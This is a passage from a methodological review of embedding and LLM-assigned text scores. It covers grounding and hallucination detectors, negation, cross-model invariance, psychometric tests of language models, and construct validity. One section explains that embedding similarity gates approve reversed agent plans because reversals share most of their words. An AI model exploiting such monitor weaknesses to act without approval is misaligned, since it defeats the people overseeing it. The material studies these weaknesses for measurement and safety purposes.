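One way to look for confounds is to test how much of a score other features of the text can explain. Li and colleagues did this for their gratitude score, which was the probability that a comment expressed gratitude, as predicted from its embedding. The comments came from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with human labels for emotions. Length and punctuation explained only 2.5% of the variance in the score, while words and topics explained 78%.

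They also tested whether the score adds anything to those features. The features alone predicted the human gratitude labels with an AUC of 0.966, and adding the score raised it to 0.983. The share of comment pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore fell by half, from 3.4% to 1.7%, so the embedding score contains information about gratitude that the features lack.

Words such as "thanks" are valid evidence of gratitude, but they can also make the score wrong, as when an insult that began "Yeah thank you" scored as grateful. To test how much the score depends on such words, researchers could compare "Thanks for your help" with "I couldn't have done it without you", which expresses gratitude without the word, and with "Thanks for nothing", which uses the word sarcastically.

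Li and colleagues propose building this kind of comparison into the score. A language model rewrites each text to remove the construct and keep everything else, and the new score is the difference between the two versions:

$$\text{score}(x)=f\big(E(x)\big)-f\big(E(x_{\text{neutral}})\big)$$

Here f is the original scoring function and x_neutral is the rewritten text. Effects of topic and length that are the same in both versions cancel out. The method depends on the quality of the rewriting, and some texts have no good rewrite. For example, removing the gratitude from "Thanks!!" leaves an empty comment.

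### Grounding scores as detectors of unsupported answers

Sinha's study of retrieval-augmented generation has some of the worst results for embeddings. Sinha set each embedding or entailment detector to catch about 95% of hallucinated answers, then counted how often it raised a false alarm about a correct one. An entailment detector uses a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. These are the results on HaluEval, a benchmark with hallucinated answers written by ChatGPT:

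| Detector | Hallucinations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, BGE-base | 94.3% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity, text-embedding-3-large | 94.9% | 100% |
| Two entailment models combined | 93.2% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 67.0% | 7% |

The judge caught fewer hallucinations, so its row isn't directly comparable with the others. Sinha estimates that embeddings would still raise false alarms on about 78% of correct answers if they only had to catch 67% of hallucinations. Flagging answers at random would catch the same share with false alarms on 67%. Entailment was not reliably better than embeddings, as a single entailment model had the same 100% false alarm rate as cosine similarity.

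Sinha also tested a score that combines cosine similarity, entailment and word-level matching. It raised false alarms on 88% of correct answers in RAGTruth, which contains answers from several language models, and on 50% in WikiBio, a set of biographies written by GPT-3. It raised none on a dataset in which Sinha created the hallucinations by swapping in answers to other questions. The score works when a wrong answer is about something else but fails when it stays on the subject of the documents, which is the more likely error for a system that has just read them.

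*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) reports a much better result on HaluEval, where cosine similarity had an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.748 for an entailment model. But the paper defines this cosine as the similarity between the answer and the question. It doesn't involve the source text, so it can't measure grounding.

Marín suspects that it detects traces of how ChatGPT writes when told to produce false answers. Correct and hallucinated answers to the same question had an average cosine of about 0.11 under all-MiniLM, not far above the 0.02 that Parupudi found for random pairs of texts. Sinha, by contrast, classified 87% of the hallucinations in 30 HaluEval examples as subtle rewordings or plausible inferences. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the two studies may have prepared the data differently.

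To get more natural errors, Marín asked a non-expert to answer 212 questions from memory, and kept the wrong answers within 20% of the length of the correct ones. The correct answer was closer to the question in 69% to 78% of pairs, depending on the encoder, compared with 88% to 97% on HaluEval. Embeddings still beat the entailment model, which ranked the correct answer higher in 57.5% of pairs. But the entailment model had no source text to check the answers against, so this was not a fair test of entailment as a grounding detector.

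Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of error. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, the person described correcting protein folding, which brought in vocabulary from a different part of biology. Cosine similarity picked the correct answer 87.8% of the time in subjects where errors tended to be of this type, but only 56.9% of the time in subjects where answers follow a standard template, such as explanations of database commands. The encoders seem to have detected unusual vocabulary more than falsehood.

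On TruthfulQA, which pairs true answers with common misconceptions, cosine similarity had an AUC of 0.365 and entailment 0.311, both worse than guessing. Marín points out that the true answers in this dataset are longer and more cautious, while the false ones are short and confident. A classifier trained on the embeddings reached 0.731, which Marín attributes to this difference in style. A benchmark with both answers written in the same style would show whether the classifier can use anything besides style to tell them apart.

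### Changing a number or a name

Small edits test grounding scores more directly, because the researcher knows what changed. *MOLDCAST* (2026) uses pairs of nearly identical sentences from real revisions, in which one version supports a claim and the other refutes it. A number changes in 61% of the test cases, a name in 21%, and a negation is added or removed in only 1%. The test compares a paraphrase of one version with both original sentences to see which is closer.

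In *MOLDCAST*, cosine similarity ranked the contradicting sentence first for only 1.2% of 3,932 queries. *MOLDCAST* counts this as a failure because it is about searching for contradictions, but the same result is desirable for a grounding score, since it means that the encoder almost always ranked the faithful sentence above the altered one.

Each version of a sentence is the right answer for one query and the wrong answer for another. A detector that used only features of the candidate sentence, such as its length or whether it contained "not", would therefore be right at most half the time. This design rules out the kind of stylistic shortcut that Marín found in TruthfulQA.

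The result is compatible with Sinha's false alarms. In *MOLDCAST*, the encoder only has to rank two versions of the same sentence, whereas a deployed detector scores a single answer and compares that score with a threshold. Suppose a faithful answer has a cosine of 0.93 with its source, and the same answer with a wrong date has 0.91. The encoder has ranked them correctly. But if other faithful answers score 0.85 because they use different words, no threshold can catch the wrong date without also flagging those answers.

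The paraphrases in *MOLDCAST* also had to keep every number and capitalised word, so an encoder could succeed by matching digits without representing the quantities. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 encoders on numerical details and found an average accuracy of 0.54, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Accuracy was 0.62 for numbers such as 0.8 and no better than guessing for four-digit whole numbers.

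In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested whether phrases such as "5 meters" had more similar embeddings when their quantities were closer. The 24 encoders ordered 68% of comparisons correctly on average, and the best ordered 75% correctly. Two widely used encoders placed 2.5 kilograms closer to 7.5 kilograms than to 3 kilograms, apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" look alike. In most of the encoders, similarity followed the spelling of the numbers more closely than their size.

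The encoders also gave equal quantities in different units, such as 1 meter and 100 centimeters, lower similarities than they should. A grounding score could therefore penalise an answer for converting units correctly. Calibration wouldn't solve this. Opitz and Michail trained a linear model to reweight each embedding's dimensions, which allows more correction than Tacheny's functions do, but average accuracy on new comparisons rose only from 66.9% to 68.4%.

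### Negation and word overlap

Negation is the standard example of what embeddings miss. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that adding "not" to a long sentence saying that funding for grants may be available left a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, higher than the 0.96 for a different two-word change that kept the sentence affirmative. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) tests whether an encoder places "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" closer to a paraphrase or to a negated copy.

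These comparisons have a confound of their own. To negate a sentence, people usually add a word and keep the rest, but to paraphrase it, they replace most of the words. If the negated copy is closer, the encoder may be ignoring the negation, or it may just be responding to the shared words. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) separates these explanations by varying meaning and word overlap independently. Here is an invented example for the sentence "We will deploy the update tonight":

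| | Many shared words | Few shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Tonight we will deploy the update | The new version goes live this evening |
| Opposite meaning | We will not deploy the update tonight | Nobody is releasing the new version this evening |

The usual comparison uses only the bottom-left and top-right cells. In natural writing, reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, and faithful restatements shared about 6%. In direct comparisons, the restatement moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as the reversal in all 180 cases. In the experiment that controlled for word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding farther in 29 of 36 comparisons.

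So the encoders did respond to negation, but shared words had a much larger effect. The response to negation matters to anyone trying to build a better encoder, but it offers little protection to a company that lets an agent act whenever its plan is similar enough to an approved one. Real reversals of an approved plan share most of its words, so they will usually pass the similarity check.

Other edits can control word overlap even more tightly. *ALEE* (2026) describes a test that swaps who did what to whom, for example by changing "The agent warned the user" to "The user warned the agent". The two sentences contain the same words, so a score based only on word counts could not distinguish them. The test also replaces words with their opposites or with broader terms, such as "penguin" with "bird", and covers many languages.

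### Testing which faults a score detects, and how strongly

Altered texts can also show which of several constructs a score reflects. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) compares false, irrelevant, incomplete and incoherent answers using scores computed from a language model's internal states. The same method would work for scores from a separate encoder. Two of the scores detected irrelevant answers with AUCs of 0.94 and 0.96 and incomplete ones with 0.83, but did not flag incoherent answers as hallucinations. A third detected incoherent answers almost perfectly. For false answers about history, even the best score reached only 0.75 on the most severe errors. A single AUC for "hallucination" would therefore depend on the mix of faults in the test set.

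For drift scores, we also want to know whether a larger change produces a larger score. *WorkflowPerturb* (2026) provides more than 44,000 altered versions of AI-written workflows, which are lists of steps for completing a task. Each version has steps removed, merged or described differently, at a level of 10%, 30% or 50%.

Graded edits like these could help with invariance testing. Because the researchers set the amount of change themselves, they can estimate each encoder's loading and intercept without a factor model, using only one score per text. Suppose encoder A gives average drift scores of 0.06, 0.14 and 0.22 at the three levels of damage, and encoder B gives 0.05, 0.09 and 0.13. A's score rises by 0.04 for every ten percentage points of damage and B's by 0.02, so B's loading is half of A's. Extending the lines back to zero damage gives intercepts of 0.02 for A and 0.03 for B.

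The weak point is measuring damage by the share of steps removed. Removing 30% of a workflow's steps can do more or less damage, since losing a security check matters more than losing a progress message. Human ratings of how serious each edit is would give a better scale. Comparing the score with them would also show whether it ranks edits by importance or just by the number of words changed.

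## Invariance and reliability tests on other measurements of AI systems

Researchers have applied parts of the invariance sequence, and related reliability tests, to questionnaires, benchmarks and scores that language models assign when prompted. Of these studies, the one most similar to a study of encoders had several language models score the same documents.

### Seven models scoring the same earnings calls

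*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) used seven models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, to score 1,946 earnings calls that S&P 500 companies held in 2024. Each model received only the managers' answers to analysts' questions, about 3,900 words per call, and scored them on 13 measures, including sentiment, uncertainty and political risk. All seven received the same definitions, scales and instructions.

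These scores come from prompting a model to read the text and output a number, without using embeddings or cosine similarity. The results therefore don't measure how much encoders disagree, although an encoder study would need the same design.

The rank correlation between two models averaged 0.52 across the 13 measures. It was 0.85 for sentiment, 0.32 for integrity and 0.23 for the "specificity ratio" (the share of words that are names, dates, amounts and similar details).

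Boustanifar and Mansouri also split the variance of each measure into its sources. On average, 34% came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, 33% from some providers' models scoring higher than others in general, and 32% from models reacting differently to particular calls. They then calculated how reliable an average of the seven models would be, both for ranking calls (G) and for the level of the score (Φ):

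| Measure | Transcript | Provider | Residual | G | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 74% | 10% | 16% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Climate risk | 59% | 10% | 31% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Uncertainty | 21% | 62% | 17% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Integrity | 13% | 59% | 28% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Specificity ratio | 4% | 68% | 28% | 0.49 | 0.22 |

With 0.80 as the standard, averaging gave reliable rankings for ten of the 13 measures and reliable levels for only five.

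The uncertainty scores resemble those from the invented encoders A and B, which ranked conversations identically but had different intercepts. The models agreed fairly well on which calls expressed more uncertainty, but they used different parts of the scale. Based on the variance shares, a team would have to average four models to reach a reliability of 0.80 for ranking calls by uncertainty, and 16 to reach 0.80 for levels of uncertainty. A team that always uses the same models doesn't need the extra 12, because a constant difference between models matters only if one of them is replaced.

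The study provides less evidence about loadings. Each model gave one score per call on each measure, so Boustanifar and Mansouri couldn't test whether several indicators of a construct behaved alike under every model. They did run a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the seven models' scores that captures the most variance. For sentiment, the seven weights were nearly equal, at 0.36 to 0.39. For integrity, they ranged from 0.20 to 0.45, so some models contributed much more to the common signal than others. As in SemDis, the researchers standardised the scores first, so the analysis doesn't test metric invariance.

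Some of the disagreement has causes that don't apply to encoders. When Best Buy's managers discussed tariffs in one call, OpenAI's model cited the tariffs and gave a political risk of 0.75. Alibaba's Qwen also mentioned them but gave 0.00, because it did not count them as political risk. For the specificity ratio, the prompt specified exactly what to count, but the models counted poorly, with word totals ranging from a tenth of the true number to more than twice that number. When the researchers substituted the true totals, the average correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.47.

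An encoder doesn't interpret instructions, and ordinary code does the arithmetic for an embedding score. The figure of 0.52 may therefore underestimate how closely encoders agree. They agreed much more closely in Tieman and Markou's comparison of average distances.

The choice of model also affected conclusions about how the scores related to the company's share price around the call. When sentiment was one standard deviation higher, the abnormal return was 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points higher, depending on the model. All seven estimates were significant, but they also differed significantly from each other. For climate risk, the estimates ran from −0.4 to 0.2, and only Qwen's was significant. Standardising had already removed differences of scale, so rescaling the scores would not have reconciled these results.

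Boustanifar and Mansouri found no significant link between the models' disagreement about a call and the spread of analysts' forecasts, trading volume or three other signs of disagreement among analysts and investors. If the models had disagreed mainly because the calls were ambiguous, analysts and investors should have disagreed about those calls too. The result therefore suggests that much of the disagreement came from the models.

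Agreement between models doesn't prove that their scores are valid. The seven models agreed most on sentiment, but their average score correlated at only 0.29 with a standard word-list measure of tone. The researchers don't treat the word list as the truth, so the low correlation shows that the two methods measure different things, but not which is better.

Scores from newer models agree more closely. The researchers rescored 250 calls with OpenAI and Google models that were current in September 2026. The correlation between the two providers' scores rose from 0.37 to 0.61 for the specificity ratio and from 0.68 to 0.73 for the clarity of managers' answers. For sentiment it barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.92.

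### Repeatable scores that differ between models

A model that gives the same text a different score each time is a poor instrument, regardless of how it compares with other models. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026) tested both the consistency of each model's scores and the agreement between models, using 15 recorded calls to a Polish call centre, cut into 552 segments. GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored every segment four times on metrics such as the caller's emotions, engagement and style of thinking.

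The researchers called a metric excellent if the intraclass correlation for a single run was at least 0.9. Of 213 metrics, 88 met this standard with GPT-4o audio, 46 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 126 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 31 met it with all three. They then checked whether the three models gave nearly the same values for those 31 metrics. For a metric on a continuous scale, this meant that two models differed on average by no more than 5% of the metric's range. Only nine of the 31 passed for every pair of models.

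Averaging four runs raised the number of metrics with excellent repeatability in all three models from 31 to 89, but only 19 of the 89 had nearly the same values in every pair of models. Averaging reduces random variation in each model's results, but not consistent differences between models.

An encoder would pass the repeatability test automatically, so the comparison of values is the useful test for embedding-based scores. It resembles a test of scalar invariance, although the researchers looked at each metric separately and fitted no factor model. The segments came from only 15 calls, so the exact counts could change with other callers.

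Upgrading a model can make some metrics worse. Between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, the number of excellent metrics rose overall but fell from 11 to 4 among those meant for personalising a conversation. Upgrading an encoder wouldn't harm repeatability in this way, but it could change the scale, even if the provider stays the same.

### Personality questionnaires

Several researchers have given language models personality tests designed for people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the scores don't have their usual meaning unless the test works the same way in models as in people. In their example, an item from a 60-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits asks whether the respondent is "inventive, finds clever ways to do things". The item should load on open-mindedness, and in a sample of 470 people its loading was 0.60. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was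 0.25, almost the same as the item's loading on neuroticism (0.24). Open-mindedness therefore explained about 36% of the variance in people's answers to the item and about 6% in GPT-4's.

This is a useful illustration but not a formal invariance test. The researchers used principal component analysis and did not test whether the loadings differed by more than chance. They had to drop 18 items because GPT-4's answer to each one never varied.

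A bigger problem is that the loadings are standardised, so they depend on how much the respondents differ from each other. Suppose the item responds to open-mindedness in exactly the same way in both groups, with a raw loading of 0.60 and an error variance of 0.64. Among people whose open-mindedness has a variance of 1, the standardised loading is 0.60. Among respondents with a variance of v, it is

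$$\frac{0.60\sqrt{v}}{\sqrt{0.36\,v+0.64}}$$

which equals 0.25 when v is about 0.12. So if runs of GPT-4 varied about an eighth as much as people do, we would get the reported result without any difference in the raw loading. The item would still be nearly useless for telling one run from another, as Sühr and colleagues conclude, but metric invariance could hold. Anyone comparing encoders on two sets of chatbots should compare raw loadings for the same reason.

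Sühr and colleagues also explain why similar average scores for models and people prove little. Questionnaires often include reversed items, such as one about being quiet in a test of extraversion. A respondent who answers 4 out of 5 to both a normal and a reversed item scores 4 and 2 after reversal, for an average of 3. People's averages on these traits are also near the middle of the scale, so a model that ignored the questions could get similar averages.

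Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested invariance between people and their digital twins. A digital twin is a language model that receives information about a real person, such as earlier survey answers, and answers new questions as that person. They used four language models and two sets of Big Five data, and varied how much information each twin received about its person.

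They tested invariance with a network in which each questionnaire item is a point and items whose answers tend to go together are linked. Clusters of items in this network are called communities. Configural invariance requires items to fall into the same communities for people and twins. If some items don't, researchers can remove them and claim partial invariance for the rest. Metric invariance requires each item to have the same network loading, which is its standardised contribution to its community, in both groups. These comparisons concern relations between items, so they don't test intercepts and can't justify comparing averages.

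In the first dataset, the answers of twins based on Gemma-4-31B formed the expected five communities regardless of how much information the twins were given. Twins based on the other three models matched people fully in some conditions and partially in most of the others. No comparison between people and twins reached metric invariance, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings. In the second dataset, the comparisons reached partial metric invariance, with differences in fewer than half of the items, but this result doesn't cover the items that researchers removed. The people's answers also didn't form clean Big Five communities in that dataset, and one comparison failed the configural step because all the agreeableness items had to be removed.

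Twins with rich information best reproduced the links between personality and other scales, but still failed the metric invariance test in the first dataset. This is relevant to the dispute between Welzel and his critics because it shows that a measure can have roughly the right relationships with outside variables even when its items work differently in the two groups.

Zhang and Ma also tried to correct the twins' answers using a sample of real answers. A separate correction for each item largely removed the differences in average trait scores, but it hardly improved the match between a person's answer and the twin's answer to the same question. Similarly, Tacheny's calibration of encoders could fix the level of the scores but not their order.

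A network test could show whether a simulated character's answers about emotions and motivations form the same communities under each encoder. A company couldn't use it to decide whether to change its alarm threshold, because that also depends on intercepts. Zhang and Ma used cosine similarity to compare free-text answers by people and twins, but they report invariance tests only for the questionnaires.

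### Benchmarks for tutors, prompts and languages

*Psychometric Analysis of MRBench V2* (Sharma, 2026) uses ratings of teaching quality as indicators. The benchmark contains 200 dialogues in which AI tutors help with mathematics, rated on eight dimensions. Six dimensions formed a single scale with an excellent fit (a CFI of 0.998 and an RMSEA of 0.058) and a generalizability of 0.974. The other two did not work as intended. Sharma also found that the measurement was not equivalent across models of different sizes.

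So a scale can fit well and rank tutors consistently but still be unsafe for comparing small models with large ones. The same check would suit composite scores such as Rath's stability index. A factor analysis could show whether the index's twelve components measure the same thing, unless Rath means them to be formative, as Welzel and his co-authors say of value scales.

A 2026 University of Washington dissertation, *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, tests invariance with prompt configurations as the groups. A configuration is one combination of choices such as the order and format of the answer options. The data cover five open-weight models and 6,005 configurations. Ordinary invariance tests can't handle thousands of groups, so the dissertation introduces a statistical model, PrismEval, that estimates one effect for each prompt choice and treats whatever remains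 for a particular task as a random deviation. Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some of the five models were more sensitive to it than others. A small set of tasks had unusual shifts in difficulty, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in those tasks.

This approach could help with embedding scores because estimating an effect for each choice of setting takes far fewer parameters than treating every configuration as an unrelated group. For example, six encoders, three pooling methods, four block sizes and two ways of cleaning the text make 144 configurations.

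The dissertation also points out that a prompt can change both the difficulty of a task and the capability of the model. If scores fall on every task, it is hard to tell which has changed. Comparing encoders avoids this problem because they all score the same finished texts.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, treated languages as the groups and about 100 language models as the respondents. The items were 250 mathematics problems translated into 11 languages and 400 multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Item response theory is a relative of factor analysis for answers that are either right or wrong. In its two-parameter version, the probability that model i answers item j correctly is

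$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Discrimination plays the role of a loading, and difficulty helps to determine the intercept. A third parameter can allow for lucky guesses.

The researchers measured how similar the order of the items was across languages. Their coefficient is 1 for identical orders and, with 11 languages, about 0.09 for unrelated ones. On the mathematics problems, it was 0.53 for difficulty, 0.41 for guessing and 0.19 for discrimination.

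Agreement on the order of the items can be low even if loadings differ little, because tiny differences decide the order when all the items have nearly the same discrimination. But when Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves and estimated the parameters separately from each, the two sets of estimates agreed strongly within each language, so the differences between languages probably aren't just noise.

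They also tested whether individual items became harder or easier in translation after allowing for the overall difficulty of each language. Compared with English, 48.3% of the tested mathematics problems and 31.8% of the multiple-choice questions shifted significantly in difficulty. Swahili was the most affected, with 69% of the multiple-choice questions shifting. Among the items that shifted, the chance of a correct answer changed by about 38 percentage points.

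For this test, the researchers linked the scales of two languages using the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least. As in Klößner and Klopp's example, the data can't confirm that these items are the invariant ones. The method would also miss a translation that made every problem harder by the same amount.

The ranking of models was much more stable than the items. The researchers chose half of the mathematics problems by their difficulty in one language and checked the result in another. The two rankings of models typically correlated at 0.95, compared with 0.88 for the multiple-choice questions. A multilingual drift score might likewise rank chatbots in the same order in English and Swahili but give misleading values for particular texts.

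### Fixed axes in a word-embedding space

Deng and Li (2026), in *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text*, did use embeddings, though they scored posts by people rather than AI systems. They studied 177,829 users of Keep, a Chinese fitness app, from 2015 to 2021. To measure goal commitment, for example, they chose anchor words for high commitment, such as "determination", and for low commitment, such as "hesitation". If p and n are the average embeddings of the two sets, and t is the average embedding of the words in a user's posts for the week, the score is

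$$\text{score}=t\cdot\frac{p-n}{\|p-n\|}$$

An axis is a direction in the embedding space, and a text's score is how far it lies along that axis. Deng and Li kept the word vectors and axes fixed for the whole period so that scores from different years would be comparable.

This score is the mean of the words' own projections, so unlike the cosines in Liu and Shu's forums, it doesn't tend to rise just because texts get longer. Scores for self-efficacy, a person's belief in being able to succeed, still had correlations with post length of between −0.15 and −0.18.

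Words can still change meaning when the axis is fixed. To check for this, Deng and Li trained a separate embedding model on each year's posts, rotated each model to line up with the main one, and compared the axes. From 2016 on, the anchor words kept a very similar order along each axis, but the direction of the axis was less stable for some constructs. Deng and Li say this is not a full test of measurement invariance in the strict sense.

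Their check does not rule out a shift in the intercept. If the app began adding the word "persist" to every check-in, scores for goal commitment would rise although nobody felt more committed, and the axis could keep its direction and the order of its anchor words. The same could happen to a persona drift score if a company added a standard closing sentence to its chatbot's answers.

The scores did better when compared with human ratings. On 518 posts rated for how specific people's goals were, the scores had a correlation of 0.895 with the ratings, compared with 0.733 for counting the anchor words. On 536 posts about physical and emotional states, the correlations were 0.850 and 0.161.

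The other constructs had no such benchmark, and some of them are hard to tell apart. Scores for four sources of self-efficacy correlated with each other at 0.79 to 0.96. Goal commitment, which comes from a different theory, correlated with those four at 0.80 to 0.84. By the logic of the multitrait-multimethod matrix, the shared embedding space may produce these correlations. But committed people may also feel more capable, and one set of embeddings is not enough to separate the two explanations.

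### Whether AI models can serve as a sample of respondents

Researchers who run a factor analysis on AI systems have to choose what counts as a case, whereas the population is fairly clear when the cases are people. Sühr and colleagues note that there is no consensus on whether a model is an individual or a population.

In their own example, Sühr and colleagues treat each run of GPT-4 as a respondent. The runs differ because the model picks its words partly at random, so the analysis describes that randomness rather than lasting differences between individuals. Each run's earlier answers also stayed in the model's context. If a run started with "agree strongly", the model might have kept its later answers consistent with that one, which would make items correlate even without an underlying trait.

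Digital twins have a clearer population, because each twin stands for a real person. But the differences between twins come from the prompt and how the model uses it. Zhang and Ma found that twins' answers varied much less than people's.

Using different models as the respondents seems closest to ordinary psychology, but many of the models are related. Sühr and colleagues count about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, many of them built on very few base models. If 102 models came from ten base models, with about the same number from each, and results from the same base correlated at 0.6, the 102 models would estimate an average only about as precisely as 16 independent models.

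Shared base models can also create factors. If half the models descended from a base model trained heavily on law, and the other half from one trained heavily on chemistry, scores on law questions would correlate across the whole sample, and so would scores on chemistry questions. A factor analysis could then report a legal and a chemical ability, although the result would reflect two companies' choices of training data. Even a single general factor may only reflect how much computing power went into training each model.

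A handful of models provides too little information for these tests. A correlation across seven independent models has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level. Seven models can also vary in at most six independent directions, so they can't support an ordinary factor model with more than six indicators, however many questions each model answers. About 100 models are enough to fit a simple factor model, but the result may not apply to other models. Dhar and colleagues used models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and caution that larger ones could change the estimates. Each new release also changes the population of models to which the result is meant to apply.

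A small set of related models is therefore a poor sample for discovering what traits AI systems have. It can still be useful for narrower purposes, such as checking whether a benchmark works the same way for each of those models.

Invariance tests across encoders largely avoid this problem because the cases are texts. Boustanifar and Mansouri had 1,946 calls, although they had only seven models. A company's own logs are a well-defined population, so it could draw a random sample of conversations from them and test whether two encoders have equal loadings and intercepts. The result would apply only to those two encoders, and claims about encoders in general would require testing many more, from different families.

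If all the conversations came from one chatbot, the result would also apply only to that chatbot. Another might drift in ways the encoders score differently, for example by changing its tone but not its subject. To learn how drift varies between AI systems in general, researchers would still need many unrelated systems, and there may not be enough of them.

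## What researchers report and what a sound validation would include

Researchers who propose a new way to measure something in text usually define it and report some kind of reliability. They seldom check whether they are measuring something else. Li and colleagues examined 17 papers from 2020 to 2025 that propose measures of concepts such as political bias, hate and solidarity. They coded each paper for seven kinds of evidence:

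| Kind of evidence | Yes | Partial | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the construct | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Review of the measure's content | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Reliability | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Agreement with an independent measure (convergent validity) | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Distinctness from topic, length and style (discriminant validity) | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Prediction of an outside outcome | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Control of confounders | 0 | 14 | 3 |

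Even the 11 passes for reliability provide little information about encoders. Eight are based on agreement between human annotators, and none of the coding notes mentions a change of encoder. One paper passed because it tested whether a language model's political answers depend on the wording of the prompt, even though it found that they do. A "yes" therefore means only that the researchers ran a suitable test, whatever the result.

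Only one study, on how teachers take up what their students say, passed for convergent validity. According to the coding notes, the study compared its measure with indicators that should track this behaviour. That sounds weaker than the independent gold standard in the coding rules, so even this pass may be generous.

Li and colleagues call the 17 papers in their audit influential but don't explain how they chose them, and they don't report any measure of agreement between coders. Many of the papers present labelled datasets or trained classifiers instead of cosine scores. Even if the sample were random, zero passes among 17 papers would be compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 16%.

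*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger review, in which 29 experts assessed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measure, 53.4% with evidence of validity, and 16.0% with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The reviewers applied a looser standard than Li and colleagues, since they counted an author's argument that a design better reflects what users want as evidence of validity. They agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.524 on 46 papers that two people coded.

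Neither review covers the monitoring scores that companies use internally. But if more than four in five published benchmarks lack even an error bar, there is little reason to assume that unpublished scores are better validated.

### Where the standards come from

If a test only has to predict one definite outcome, researchers can validate it by correlating the two. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with the harder case, in which no available outcome fully defines the quality of interest. Suppose a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation shows how well the test predicts sweating, with no interpretation needed. But to claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety, researchers must rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. That takes several kinds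 of evidence, including friends' ratings of tenseness, the scores of patients with anxiety disorders, and the absence of a correlation with career aims.

Persona drift is a construct of this kind. We would expect a valid drift score to rise when a developer deletes the persona from the chatbot's instructions, to match the judgements of readers who know the persona, and to stay the same when the user changes the subject. None of these results alone would show that the score measures persona drift.

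*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible. By this definition, agreement between two sizes of MiniLM is evidence of reliability, while agreement between an encoder and a human reader is much closer to evidence of validity.

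Data from 1934 on schoolchildren show how misleading a single method can be. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Most of what the two sets of ratings had in common came from using the same method, asking classmates.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which compared 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings better than a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, were also closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. The researchers didn't remove the effect of general ability, which could explain part of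 the BBQ result. Still, drift and coherence scores from the same encoder share more of their method than two multiple-choice tests do, so there is good reason to check them for the same problem.

Later theorists disagreed about how much the word "validity" should cover. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick rejects the division into separate types of validity and treats the social consequences of using a score as part of its validity. On this view, if a drift alarm led a company to cut off speakers of one dialect more often, that would count against the alarm's validity.

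The psychometrician Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a much narrower definition in 2004. They hold that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations are at most evidence for this, and the consequences of using the test are a separate matter. For example, if users happened to change the subject whenever the model drifted from its persona, a score that depends only on topic would correlate with persona drift even though drift was not causing the differences in score.

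The causal definition suits AI scores well because researchers can edit a text and see whether the score changes. It isn't sufficient in practice, because persona drift can cause a small change in a cosine while a new topic causes a large one, so we still need discriminant evidence. The definition also requires persona drift to be a single property that can change the score, and it may instead be a label for several unrelated changes.

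Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on validating measures, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Adapting the tests to embeddings

Researchers can't check an embedding's validity by reading its content or correlating its total score with another test. In *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions*, Fang, Nguyen and Oberski (2022) instead tested embeddings on 5,436 survey questions that they built from templates.

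In one study, researchers tested content validity by training a simple classifier to recover properties such as a question's length, phrasing and concept from its embedding, and compared the results with those for random vectors. For convergent and discriminant validity, they used triples of questions. For example, "How good is the state of health services in your country?" should be closer to the same question about medical services than to the one about religious services. The expected pair was closer in 95% to 98% of cases under three encoders built for comparing sentences, but not consistently under BERT, fastText or GloVe.

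A harder version required a question to be closer to a rephrased question about the same concept than to an identically phrased question about a different concept. The three sentence encoders succeeded in 87% to 99% of cases.

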